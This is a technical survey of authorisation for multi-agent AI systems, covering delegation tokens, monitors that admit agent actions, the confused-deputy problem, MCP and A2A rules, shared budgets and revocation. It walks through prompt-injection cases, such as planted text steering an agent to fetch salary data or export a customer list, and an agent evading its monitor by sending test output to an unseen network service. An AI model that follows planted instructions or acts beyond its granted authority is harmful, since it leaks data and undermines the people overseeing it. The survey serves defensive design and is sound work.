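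Macaroons have two main weaknesses. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, since anyone who knew $K$ could also forge one. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so a thief can use a stolen one within its caveats unless a caveat ties it to a particular device or user. Adding a caveat restricts only the new copy, and the agent that added it keeps the broader original.

Biscuit tokens address the first weakness with public-key signatures, as *Vouchsafe* (2026) explains. Each holder adds a signed block containing facts, rules and checks in a small logic language, and anyone with the public key can verify the token offline. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, notes that in OAuth, the most widely used authorisation framework, only the authorisation server can narrow a token's scope. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) says that AIP uses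 a compact signed token for a single hop and Biscuit tokens for longer chains. AIP's test implementations rejected all 600 attempted attacks and took 0.049 milliseconds to verify a token.

*InterSAGE* (2026) does not use a logic language. An issuer signs the agent's maximum set of capabilities at the start, and narrowing that set later requires only a set intersection and a signature check each time. This is simpler to verify, but a set of capabilities cannot express a condition such as "only after the reviewer has approved the draft" unless someone defines a separate capability for it.

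A macaroon shows which limits apply but not necessarily who imposed them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore keeps the full chain of delegation alongside the final set of permissions. A policy can then treat the same permission differently depending on who passed it on, for example by refusing to let an outside analysis agent delegate at all.

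### From grants to effects

The subset rule limits what agents' grants allow, but whether their actual effects stay within those grants depends on the running system, and agents may change while they work. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that a user asked to diagnose a failed test. The agent later replaces its local test routine with one that uses the network, or hands the next stage to an agent that releases software. The original grant is still active, but the user never considered what these new components could do with it.

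Zhang and Zhang represent a grant as a lease $L$, which contains a goal, a phase of the task, a set of resources, a set of effect types and a maximum number of actions. One lease is no greater than another if none of its parts is broader. The lease's scope, $\mathrm{Scope}(L)$, contains every effect of a permitted type that touches only permitted resources. The user sets a ceiling that nothing during the task can raise. Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority can shrink freely, or grow if the agent meets stated conditions, such as passing a set of tests.

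Their non-amplification theorem states that for every execution $\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{Effects}(\sigma) \subseteq \bigcup_{L \in \mathrm{Granted}(\sigma)} \mathrm{Scope}(L)$$

where $\mathrm{Granted}(\sigma)$ is the set of ceilings that the user issued directly. However much the agent changes, and however many other agents it uses, every protected effect lies within something the user granted. The theorem has six assumptions:

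- **Complete mediation:** with this, the proof only has to consider actions that the monitor admitted.
- **A sound view:** the monitor's estimate of what the agent could do under a lease includes everything it really could do. This connects the monitor's possibly outdated picture to the actual state.
- **Sound admission:** the monitor admits an action only if its checks pass, including a check that this estimate lies within the lease's scope.
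- **Attenuating delegation:** each new lease is no greater than its parent or the subtask requires, and every chain is finite. This traces the agent's authority back to a ceiling that the user issued.
- **Monitor integrity:** the agent cannot alter the monitor, its leases or its log, so the decisions in the proof are genuine.
- **A single lease:** each action relies on exactly one lease.

The last assumption matters because an effect has both a type and a set of resources. Suppose one lease lets the agent read the records and another lets it send the summary to Alice. If an action could combine the leases, the agent might take "send" from one and "records" from the other, and so send the records, which neither lease allows. The user must also keep these permissions in separate leases, because a single lease that allowed reading and sending, and covered the records, the summary and Alice's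 inbox, would let the agent send her the records.

The proof goes through the admitted actions one at a time. Let $S$ be the system's real state and $\hat{S}$ the monitor's view of it. Let $\mathcal{A}(S,L)$ be everything the agent could achieve through actions that $L$ permits, and $\mathcal{A}^{\#}(\hat{S},L)$ the monitor's estimate of this. For an action $a$ under lease $L$, which derives from the user's ceiling $L_r$,

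$$\mathrm{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(S,L) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^{\#}(\hat{S},L) \subseteq \mathrm{Scope}(L) \subseteq \mathrm{Scope}(L_r)$$

The first step holds because $a$ is one of the actions the agent could perform. The next three follow from the sound view, sound admission and attenuation.

Zhang and Zhang show that the theorem fails without the sound view, even if every other assumption holds. In their counterexample, an agent may edit a repository and run local tests. Its software loads a new network service without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests and directs their output to that service. The monitor sees a request to run local tests and correctly admits it. Data leaves the machine, and the agent can repeat the action without limit.

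Most of the difficulty therefore lies in estimating what an agent could achieve with its permitted actions. No algorithm can compute this exactly if those actions include shell commands, so the monitor has to overestimate and will refuse some harmless actions. Zhang and Zhang treat finding a usable estimate as an open problem, and they have not measured how often agents exceed the authority they were granted in practice.

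If an agent can earn more authority by producing evidence of its own good record, for example by running the tests itself, an attacker who controls the agent can do the same. The guaranteed limit on the agent's authority is therefore still the ceiling. A lower limit requires a condition that the agent cannot meet alone, such as a person's signature.

The theorem does not cover information flow. An agent can read the records under one lease and send Alice a message under another, and both effects will be within their scopes even if the message reveals what the agent read. Zhang and Zhang state that their result is weaker than noninterference, which requires that changing the secret records cannot change what Alice receives.

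### The confused deputy

Agents and services often have their own authority in addition to what a user gives them. Tallam asks whether an agent working for another agent should have that agent's authority, its own, or neither. If it can use both, an attacker may be able to exploit the working agent's own authority without breaking the subset rule at any hop.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler stored statistics about its use in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the operators allowed it to write to any file in the directory SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered (SYSX)BILL, which held the company's billing records. The user was not allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it wrote the debugging output over the records.

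Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler was supposed to use its own authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one applied. Checking the file name would not have solved the problem, because SYSX contained other sensitive files and some users might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

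Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. Since the user had no capability for the billing file, they could not have passed one to the compiler.

The same thing can happen in the report task. Suppose the reviewing agent has access to a salary database for another job. The drafting agent, misled by text planted in the records, asks the reviewing agent to check the draft against that database and include the relevant entries in its comments. Every grant in the chain is a subset of the one before, but the drafting agent obtains salary data that the user's grant did not cover.

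### Authority to cause

One remedy is to intersect the permissions, so that a deputy working for a user can do only what both may do. This would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because users had no right to write to the statistics file either.

Gallo's payment example shows that the problem is more general. A customer asks a payment gateway to pay for an order. The customer is entitled to have the payment made but, unlike the gateway, cannot transfer money through the banking system. The intersection of their permissions therefore excludes bank transfers, so a gateway limited to that intersection would have to refuse every payment.

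Gallo therefore defines a request's original authority as what the requester may cause, including effects that only someone else can carry out. This separates three kinds of action that look alike if a system checks only the deputy's own permissions:

| Action | Was the requester entitled to cause it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler writes its statistics | Not relevant, because the compiler acts for itself | Allowed under the compiler's own authority |
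| The gateway transfers money for an order | Yes | Allowed as part of the request |
| The compiler overwrites the billing file | No | Refused |

Under this rule, an agent authorised only to summarise a document cannot validly follow a hidden instruction in that document to delete files, even if the agent has its own permission to delete them.

To apply the rule, a system needs to know which request led to each action. Gallo proves that no system can have all three of the following properties:

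- its decisions ignore the chain of requests behind an action;
- a service can have its own authority alongside the authority that comes with a request;
- no request can make a service use authority that the requester was not entitled to invoke.

Suppose a system had all three properties, and a request named a target that only the service's own authority covered. A decision that ignored the chain of requests would allow the action because the service had permission, violating the third property. Gallo gives up the first property because services such as the gateway need their own authority and the third property is the goal. Each step must therefore carry evidence that links it to the step before. Macaroons alone do not provide this evidence, because an agent can use one it received for a different task.

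Gallo's model assumes that nobody can forge this evidence, but it does not specify how to produce it or how to distinguish an action caused by a request from one that a service started on its own. A compromised service could escape the limit by reporting an action caused by a request as one it started itself. The distinction is particularly hard to draw for an AI agent, because any text that its model has read may have influenced the next action.

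The payment also requires translating between two sets of rules. The customer's authority covers an order and its price, while the bank's rules cover accounts and transfers, so neither set can be a subset of the other. Gallo replaces the subset rule with $G_{i+1} \subseteq T_i(G_i)$, where $T_i$ translates the permissions at one hop into the terms of the next. Gallo takes each translation as given, so if one turns permission to pay for one order into permission to debit the account freely, every hop can obey the rule while the bank allows far more than the customer did.

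## Does a permission keep its meaning as it passes between services?

Gallo's rule for payments assumes a correct translation from the customer's permissions into the bank's. The report task also needs a translation, and Zhou and Zhang describe how it can fail while every component works. The user allows the agent to send one summary, $S$, to Alice. The policy records both limits correctly, but the system then issues a token that means only "may send mail". If the agent addresses a message to Bob, the mail service confirms that the token is valid for sending mail and delivers the message.

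The system dropped the limits on recipient and content when it turned the policy into a token, so the mail service cannot recover them from the token.

### The translation condition

Zhou and Zhang's condition for preserving a policy applies to the deployed controls as a whole:

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

- $P$ is the policy that the user or organisation approved.
- $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it.
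- $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is every effect that those controls allow.
- $\alpha$ translates concrete effects into the policy's terms, for example from a transmission to a particular address into "send $S$ to Alice".
- $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects, in those terms, that the policy allows.

Suppose Alice and Bob are the only possible recipients, and a message can contain either the summary $S$ or the raw report $R$. The policy allows only one of the four combinations, sending the summary to Alice, so $[\![P]\!] = \{(\text{Alice}, S)\}$. The token and the mail service together allow all four, so the condition fails with three counterexamples: $(\text{Alice}, R)$, $(\text{Bob}, S)$ and $(\text{Bob}, R)$.

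If every message must pass the monitor first, only $(\text{Alice}, S)$ can get through, so the condition holds even though the token is as broad as before. The limits can be in the token, the service's own rules or an earlier check, as long as every route to the effect passes through something that enforces them.

The result also depends on the translation $\alpha$. If Alice's address in the directory is a mailing list with ten members, a translation that records the effect as "send $S$ to Alice" will satisfy the condition even though ten people receive the summary. When it is uncertain who will receive a message, the translation has to include every recipient the message might reach. The deployment will then block some harmless messages, but the condition allows such blocking.

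Zhou and Zhang say that a program can check the condition under three assumptions. The policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects must be in a language simple enough for the comparison to be decidable, $\alpha$ must include every resource that a call could reach, and the agent must be unable to bypass the controls. They suggest using either conditions over finite sets, as in the example with four combinations, or Datalog, a language of logical rules. Datalog needs a further restriction because, although a program can always evaluate Datalog rules on a fixed set of facts, no algorithm can decide for every pair of recursive Datalog programs whether one allows only what the other allows.

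A policy that limits the order or total of effects has to apply to whole histories rather than single effects. If a policy allows only one message to Alice, each of two messages is allowed on its own, but a history that contains both violates the policy.

The condition doesn't test whether $P$ is what the user wanted. Zhou and Zhang treat that as a separate obligation. They recommend that the approval screen clearly show the recipient and content limits, and that the system record the exact version the user approved. Otherwise the later checks could enforce a policy the user never agreed to.

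### Describing what a tool does

To compute $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$, someone has to know what each tool call can do. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which are explicit descriptions of the resources that an operation may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data and what it may change in other systems. Before a call runs, the monitor compares its contract with the policy. If $\mathrm{Eff}(c)$ is the set of effects that call $c$ can really have, in the policy's terms, and $C(c)$ is the set in its contract, the check is sound when

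$$\mathrm{Eff}(c) \subseteq C(c) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

The monitor can test only the second inclusion. The first is a claim about the tool's code, and it is false if the contract omits one of the tool's effects. For example, the mail tool might send a copy of every message to an archive run by another company. The contract may have omitted this from the start, or the developer may have added the archive in an update without changing the contract. The tool's name and arguments stay the same in both cases, so the monitor approves a disclosure that the policy forbids. A contract that lists effects the tool cannot have is safer, but it makes the monitor refuse actions that the policy permits.

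Several systems already contain part of such a contract. Zhou and Zhang cite AC4A and Fides. In AC4A, each application supplies functions that identify the permissions a call needs. In Fides, trusted code around each tool labels the results as confidential or unreliable. The website sitemaps in ceLLMate serve a similar purpose for browser requests.

Millstone and colleagues use a connector to translate each call into an agent, an action, a resource and a set of records and fields. For example, a request to list issues in the project tracker Jira becomes the action "list" on the issue collection, with the requested filter and maximum number of records as arguments. If the connector omits a field that matters to the policy, the system must deny that path or govern it separately. A mail connector that translated "to" but not "bcc" would let a message addressed to Alice also reach Bob.

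The connector also has to cover replies, because record counts, page markers, error messages and timing can all reveal information about records that the monitor removed. Automated analysis of the policy does not find gaps in this coverage. The tools for Cedar, the policy language in Millstone and colleagues' prototype, can detect conflicting or ineffective rules, but only with a type schema that accurately represents the connector's mapping.

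### How much tools declare

Most tools come with little information that could be used to write an effect contract. The most direct count comes from Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They searched GitHub for MCP servers, ranked the results by stars and screened them by hand until they had 100 projects. They then connected a client program to each server and collected 1,856 tool definitions in all. Every tool had a name, a description and an input schema, which specifies the arguments it accepts, but only 234 (12.6%) had an output schema, which specifies the form of the reply.

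The 12.6% figure is not an estimate for all MCP tools, because the study covered popular projects and excluded servers that generate their tool definitions while running. The figure also overstates how much a monitor can learn about a tool's effects. An output schema can show that a reply contains a field called "salary", which helps a monitor filter the reply, but it doesn't show whether the tool also sent the salary somewhere else.

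Shi and colleagues found that 65% of tool descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned security restrictions or limits on access. One server, Markdownify, offered a tool with the description "Convert a webpage to markdown" and one required argument, a web address string. The definition was accurate, but the tool would also fetch pages from the server's own private network, so an attacker could use it to read internal data.

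MCP also has optional safety annotations, which let a developer mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tested a random sample of 400 locally run servers from npm, a public library of software packages. Only 195 started and completed the opening exchange. None of their 2,766 tools had a seriously malformed schema, but 58.8% had no safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of servers. Afsar concludes that curated samples make the ecosystem look better than it is. However, 82.5% of the tools in the popular projects that Shi and colleagues studied had no annotations, so the rate varies widely with the choice of sample. Annotations are also the developer's own statements about a tool, so a monitor that relies on them has to trust the developer.

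Stale contracts are hard to detect from public records. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the public MCP registry, covering 21,643 servers. None of the records contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. To learn whether an update changed a tool, a reviewer has to obtain both versions of the server and compare them.

Checking only the servers that change most often would miss most changed descriptions. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the registry's server descriptions for 89 days. Re-auditing the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. It would have caught only about 10% of all servers with changed descriptions, because roughly half of the changes were in new servers, which had no history to rank.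 Bharti measured only changes in text, and a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same.

### What a token can carry

OAuth separates the authorisation server, which issues a token, from the service that accepts it. The usual way to limit a token is a scope, a short string such as `files:read`. A scope works well if both sides agree on its meaning and somebody foresaw the need for that limit. A mail service is likely to define a scope for sending mail, but not one for sending a particular summary to Alice.

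Two extensions to OAuth can convey more about a permission. A rich authorisation request describes the permission as structured data, so it could name Alice as the only recipient. Token exchange lets a client trade one token for another meant for a particular service later in the chain. Millstone and colleagues observe that these mechanisms help only if the authorisation server has the agent's assignment and every service can enforce the resulting permission.

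| Mechanism | What it adds | What would stop the message to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A named category of access | A check before the mail service |
| Rich authorisation request | Structured limits, such as a recipient | The mail service, if it checks the recipient |
| Token exchange | A new token for one service | Whatever limits the new token contains |

In the report task, the user can name Alice at the start, but a token issued then cannot identify the summary, which does not exist until Sanitize has run. The system must either obtain a new token once the summary is ready or have the monitor enforce the limit on content.

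### Delegation and impersonation

A token also determines who is recorded as taking an action. In Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), an agent uses an employee's own token to call a customer database. A prompt injection makes it export the customer list at 2 a.m., and the logs show an employee with valid access running an ordinary export. This is impersonation, because the service cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. Delegation lets the service identify both the agent and the person who authorised it.

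The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, recommended in October 2025 that agents use delegated authority instead of impersonating users. The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, has provided a mechanism for this since January 2020. It defines a token with two identities, with the `sub` field naming the person who delegated and the `act` field naming the party acting for them. Darinor writes that most systems for running agents do not use this mechanism.

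With both names, the customer database could refuse bulk exports to agents but allow them to employees, and an investigator could see that a program made the request. But the names do not restore a lost limit, so a token that names the user and the drafting agent and grants permission to send mail still lets the agent write to Bob. Longer chains are harder still. If the reviewing agent calls the analysis agent, a service may need to know about both, and Darinor describes the chain of delegation as something "nobody enforces yet".

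### The current protocol rules

The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, in the version of 28 July 2026, build on OAuth 2.1 and apply to servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates over standard input and output is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, so the protocol does not limit their scope. Afsar counted the servers in the official registry in August 2026, and at least 30.7% offered this kind of connection.

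A client first contacts a remote server without a token, and the server can name the required scopes when it refuses the request. If it names none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but nothing in the exchange checks that it does.

An agent that later needs more permissions goes through step-up authorisation. Suppose it holds `files:read` and tries to change a file. The server refuses the request and identifies `files:write` as the required scope, and the client requests a new token with both scopes. The user does not have to approve the same access again, but the token accumulates scopes during the task and may end up combining permissions that no single step needed together.

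The rules also forbid a server from passing on the token it received. If the agent calls a mail server that relies on another company's mail system, the server needs a second credential for that system. The ban stops one service from reusing a token meant for another, but it also means the agent's scopes do not apply beyond the first server. Whoever issues the second credential has to state the limits again, and the protocol does not require that credential to be as narrow as the first.

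*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six refinements to authorisation in the July version and says none introduces a fundamentally new concept. For example, clients must now check which authorisation server a response came from if the response identifies it, and credentials stay bound to the server that issued them. These changes make it harder to confuse one issuer with another, but they do not make the meaning of a scope more precise.

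Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing work to another agent, which may belong to a different organisation. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A's unit of work as a task with an identifier, a state and a history. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A version 1.0 requires an authorisation check on every operation. An agent that asks for a list of tasks sees only those it may access, and knowing a task's identifier does not entitle it to read or cancel the task. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) says a server should also give the same answer whether a task does not exist or the caller may not see it, because different answers would let an outsider discover which tasks exist.

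A2A also has a procedure for permissions that nobody anticipated. If the reviewing agent finds that it needs the original figures, it moves its task to a state called AUTH_REQUIRED and explains what it needs. The drafting agent can supply the permission, refuse, or pass the request up to the user. Ghumare describes several safeguards:

- Entering the state does not authorise anything by itself.
- An agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one interruption covers later messages in the same task.
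- The credential should reach the agent that asked for it over a separate channel, since every agent in the chain could read it in an ordinary message.

These rules protect the request for permission but don't describe the work. An agent advertises its skills as names, tags and examples, and A2A gives them no formal meaning. A skill called "review a draft" might involve sending the draft to an outside company. A developer can sign the card that lists the skills to show that nobody has altered it, but the signature doesn't establish that the list is complete or that the organisation behind it is trustworthy. Zhou and Zhang conclude that MCP and A2A standardise endpoint authentication and coarse scopes, but leave limits on individual operations to other mechanisms.

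### Standards in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still consulting on what a standard for agents should cover. In February, NIST published a concept paper from its NCCoE project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking how agents differ from other software, how an organisation should identify them, and how existing standards would need to change. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a November conference session on NIST's next steps. On 27 October, NIST published design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents.

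Much of the protocol work happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, but it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts and approves it. One draft describes an agent identity management system (AIMS) that combines OAuth with existing work on workload identity. A workload identity lets a running program prove what it is with a short-lived credential instead of a permanent key. The credential identifies the calling agent, but the scopes or other limits still have to come from OAuth.

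Two separate proposals share the name AAuth, and both began as individual drafts. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version extends OAuth to agents that deal with people by telephone or text message, where the usual login page is unavailable. Dick Hardt's version is a new protocol in which each agent signs its requests with its own key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

*OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), another individual draft, adds fields to OAuth's tokens and messages so that several agents can work under one authorisation without each repeatedly contacting the authorisation server. The fields limit the authority of both the group and each member. The draft has experimental status and expires on 31 December 2026.

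## Why is a valid credential not enough?

A token can carry a limit of one purchase, but it cannot show whether another agent has already bought the item, what else the agent holding it has done during the task, or whether the user has since withdrawn permission. These facts change after the token is issued, so the system has to record them separately and consult the record at every check.

### One purchase, two buyers

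Suppose a user allows one purchase, and the user's agent asks two other agents to look for a good offer. It passes its permission to both, limiting each to one purchase. Neither grant exceeds the original, so both obey the subset rule. Each agent finds an offer and uses its token to buy the item. The shop accepts both tokens as valid, and the user receives two items.

A shared count of remaining purchases does not solve the problem by itself. Both requests may read the count while it is still one, and each may then make its purchase and write zero. The final count looks correct, although two purchases took place. The check and the deduction have to be atomic, meaning no other request can use the count between them.

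Let $a$ be the number of purchases still available, $r$ the number reserved for purchases in progress, $s$ the number spent, and $B$ the number the user allowed. The conservation rule is

$$a + r + s = B, \qquad a, r, s \ge 0$$

Three operations can change these amounts:

- **Reserve** requires $a \ge 1$ and moves one unit from $a$ to $r$.
- **Settle** moves one unit from $r$ to $s$ when the purchase succeeds.
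- **Release** moves one unit from $r$ back to $a$ when the purchase certainly did not happen.

With $B = 1$, the amounts $(a, r, s)$ start at $(1, 0, 0)$. The first agent's reservation changes them to $(0, 1, 0)$, and the second agent's reservation then fails because nothing is available. Every operation moves a unit from one amount to another, so the total never changes and $r + s$ never exceeds $B$. If every purchase needs its own reservation, the user receives at most one item.

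A separate reserved amount lets the system return a unit when a purchase fails. The monitor in the report task uses a simpler version, which deducts the attempt before running the mail tool and never returns it.

### Budgets across several services

A single shared record works only while every agent can reach it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, extend the rule to agents whose services may crash or lose contact with each other. They divide the budget into credits and give each credit to one trusted local store, so an agent can spend its share without contacting the others. A budget can cover several quantities, such as money and paid calls, and the rule applies to each separately:

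$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{committed} + \text{forfeited} = \text{issued}$$

A credit moves through these amounts as follows:

1. To pass credit to another service, the sender's store removes it from the available amount and marks it as in transit. One decision record then changes from "pending" to either "accepted" or "cancelled", and can never change again. The credit therefore cannot end up on both sides.
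2. Before an action, the agent's store reserves the most that the action could cost. The reservation applies only to that action and that recipient.
3. Before the request leaves, the store moves the reservation into quarantine and signs a permit. A trusted gateway in front of the outside service accepts a new request only with this permit.
4. When a signed receipt arrives, the store commits the actual cost and makes the remainder available again.
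5. If the outcome stays unknown, the amount stays in quarantine. An administrator can forfeit it, which means that nobody can ever spend it.

Quarantine prevents an error that the simpler rule allows. Suppose a user allows two paid calls, and a coordinator gives one each to agents A and B. B makes its call. A sends a request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives A's allowance to B, which makes a second call. A's request then completes, so the agents have made three calls when the user allowed only two.

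The coordinator cannot distinguish a request that never arrived from one whose reply is late, so waiting longer before the refund would not help. Zhu and Wang allow a refund after dispatch only with signed proof that the gateway did not accept the request and never will. To provide this proof, the gateway first installs a fence, a rule that rejects any request under the old credit that the gateway has not already accepted.

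If two branches of a task end at the same reviewing agent, that agent cannot simply add their reported balances, because both may include the same unit. The store may combine two credits only after confirming that they share no units.

Spending stays within the budget even if messages arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all, processes crash and restart, or a network partition cuts some services off from others. It can exceed the budget if a trusted store loses or corrupts its records, an agent has another route to the service, or the service can charge more than the reserved maximum. The design also reduces availability, because credit may remain in quarantine indefinitely and an isolated agent that has spent its share has to wait.

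Zhu and Wang prove that a system can prevent two disconnected agents from overspending a shared budget only by assigning the budget in advance or making at least one agent wait. Suppose one unit remains, the system has assigned it to neither agent, and a network partition separates them. If each agent must be able to spend the unit using only local information, each must approve a purchase when it alone receives a request. When both receive requests, neither can tell that the other has one, so both approve and they spend the same unit twice.

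To test the design, Zhu and Wang described it in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as states and transitions. A program explored all 16,592 reachable states of a version with two units and two actors and found no violation. After they allowed refunds on a timeout, the program found an unsafe refund within four steps. They also ran a prototype as two processes with separate databases and killed a process nine times at critical moments. All ten test cases stayed within budget.

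The prototype did not transfer credit between agents' stores or combine credits from two branches. The evidence for those operations consists of handwritten proofs and small models.

### When two permitted actions are forbidden together

A budget limits how much agents do, but some rules depend on which actions they have already taken. For example, Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file forbids combining two actions that are each allowed separately. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) generalises this idea into a check on every request from a chain of agents.

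The monitor keeps a set $H$ of the types of action that the agents have taken during the session. The policy contains a set $X$ of pairs that must not both occur. The monitor admits an action of type $t$ only if

$$\forall h \in H:\; \{h, t\} \notin X$$

and then adds $t$ to $H$. The policy can also forbid longer sequences. An agent might read a record, copy it into a new document and send that document to a colleague, for example, without completing any forbidden pair.

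This check is part of one of the six conditions that Muruaga sets for admitting an action:

- **Identity:** the agent has a verified place in the delegation chain.
- **Scope:** the action is within the agent's permissions and budget, and completes no forbidden combination.
- **Context:** the request belongs to this task, policy version and set of parameters, so nobody can replay it elsewhere.
- **Approval:** a high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
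- **Evidence:** the monitor can record the action, and refuses it otherwise.
- **Intent:** the action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

Muruaga's composition theorem concerns outcomes that require two particular types of action, such as a leak that requires reading and sending. If $X$ contains a necessary pair for every prohibited outcome, no sequence of admitted actions can produce any of those outcomes, because the monitor finds the first action of the pair in $H$ and refuses whichever comes second.

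The theorem assumes that the monitor decides requests one at a time. If one agent asks to read while another asks to send, and the monitor checks both requests against an empty history, it will admit both. This is the same race as in the purchase example, and an atomic check and update prevents it here too.

The theorem also requires the list of forbidden pairs to be complete and to stay fixed during the session. Before the session starts, the user can lift the ban on a pair by declaring a task that explicitly allows both types of action. The report task would need this exception. Once the ban is lifted, the rule no longer distinguishes the summary from the raw report, so the monitor still has to check that Sanitize produced the message.

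Muruaga tested the rules on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions. The rules blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks, but removing a single pair from $X$ let 39.9% succeed. Even with every pair in $X$, 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks succeeded. These needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take.

A second test used AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result did not depend on whether the model resisted. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the results were:

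| Type of attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of the same type as one the task needed, such as creating a calendar event. The other four used a combination missing from $X$. The rules also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve held actions.

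These figures do not show that history rules are necessary, because Progent, which checks individual tool calls against handwritten policies, also stopped every attack in Muruaga's matched comparison. The history covers only one session, so the rules do not prevent an agent from reading data in one session and sending it in the next. Nobody has yet checked the proofs by computer.

### Withdrawing a permission

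Authority can also become unsafe because of an event elsewhere in the delegation chain. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a case in which agent A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and an attacker then compromises A. B's and C's credentials are still valid, so a service that checks only C's token would accept it.

Khan and Syed therefore distinguish the authority that agent $i$ received, $D_i$, from the authority it may use at time $t$, $E_i(t)$, and require $E_i(t) \subseteq D_i$. A warning about A can reduce what C may do on A's task without affecting C's unrelated tasks. If required security information is missing or out of date, the monitor refuses the request. The paper presents a model with worked examples but no experiments, and it relies on another system to detect the compromise.

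When a user withdraws a permission altogether, the system must stop new actions, apply the withdrawal to every agent that depended on the permission, and handle requests already sent. New actions stop only when the change takes effect at each service. If an agent makes $v$ calls per second, a service caches the permission for $T$ seconds and notice of the withdrawal takes $\delta$ seconds to arrive, the agent can make up to about $v(T + \delta)$ calls after the withdrawal. Two calls per second, a 60-second cache and a 10-second delay would allow about 140 calls.

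Finding the dependent agents is harder when several principals share an agent. Suppose the drafting agent and a colleague's agent have both authorised the same reviewing agent, which passes figures to an analysis agent. If the drafting agent's delegation ends, the reviewing agent still has authority from the colleague's agent. A system that removes every agent below the withdrawn delegation would wrongly cut off the reviewing and analysis agents.

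Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as the edges of a graph $G$. Let $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ be the agents that at least one chain of valid delegations connects to an original source of authority, called a root. Withdrawing delegation $e$ should remove exactly

$$T(e) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

These are the agents whose every path to a root used $e$. The reviewer has another path, so it keeps its access.

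If both delegations to the reviewer are withdrawn together, the system must remove both from the graph before it works out which agents are still connected. If it calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately, it removes no one, because each calculation still includes the other delegation. In tests on random graphs, combining separate results missed at least one agent that should have been removed in about 21% of cases.

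Liu and colleagues also let a service check the result without contacting a central authority. Each organisation signs a complete list of the delegations its agents have accepted, so whoever issues a revocation cannot hide a delegation path that survives it.

One study replayed 500 runs of 25 set-ups built with LangGraph, a framework for multi-agent workflows. In 13 of the set-ups, at least one agent had several delegators. When one delegator withdrew authority from a shared agent and another remained, the study's proposed rule kept the agent authorised in all 320 cases, whereas removing the whole branch cut it off every time. Revoking authority only within one organisation failed in all 880 cases where the revocation should have extended to another. The workflows were controlled examples, so these counts test the implementation and do not estimate how common the errors are.

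The rule works only if one surviving path is enough to justify access. If a policy requires approval from both a manager and a security team, losing either approval should end the agent's access, so the system needs a different formula. Liu and colleagues also leave another part of the system to deliver revocation notices.

### When has the work stopped?

An agent may have queued a message or scheduled a job before it lost its authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines a condition for such work called root-scoped quiescence. It holds when authority from one withdrawn grant can no longer cause a new protected effect and the system has accounted for every relevant request that a service accepted earlier.

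The usual signs that an agent has stopped do not prove that its work has ended. A remote agent can acknowledge a cancellation while its work continues, and a program can exit after starting jobs elsewhere. Revoking a token does not stop a message already in a queue if the queue checks tokens only on arrival.

Zhu and Wang's protocol has four steps:

1. The issuer retires the grant, an event called the cut. Nobody can issue or delegate further authority under it.
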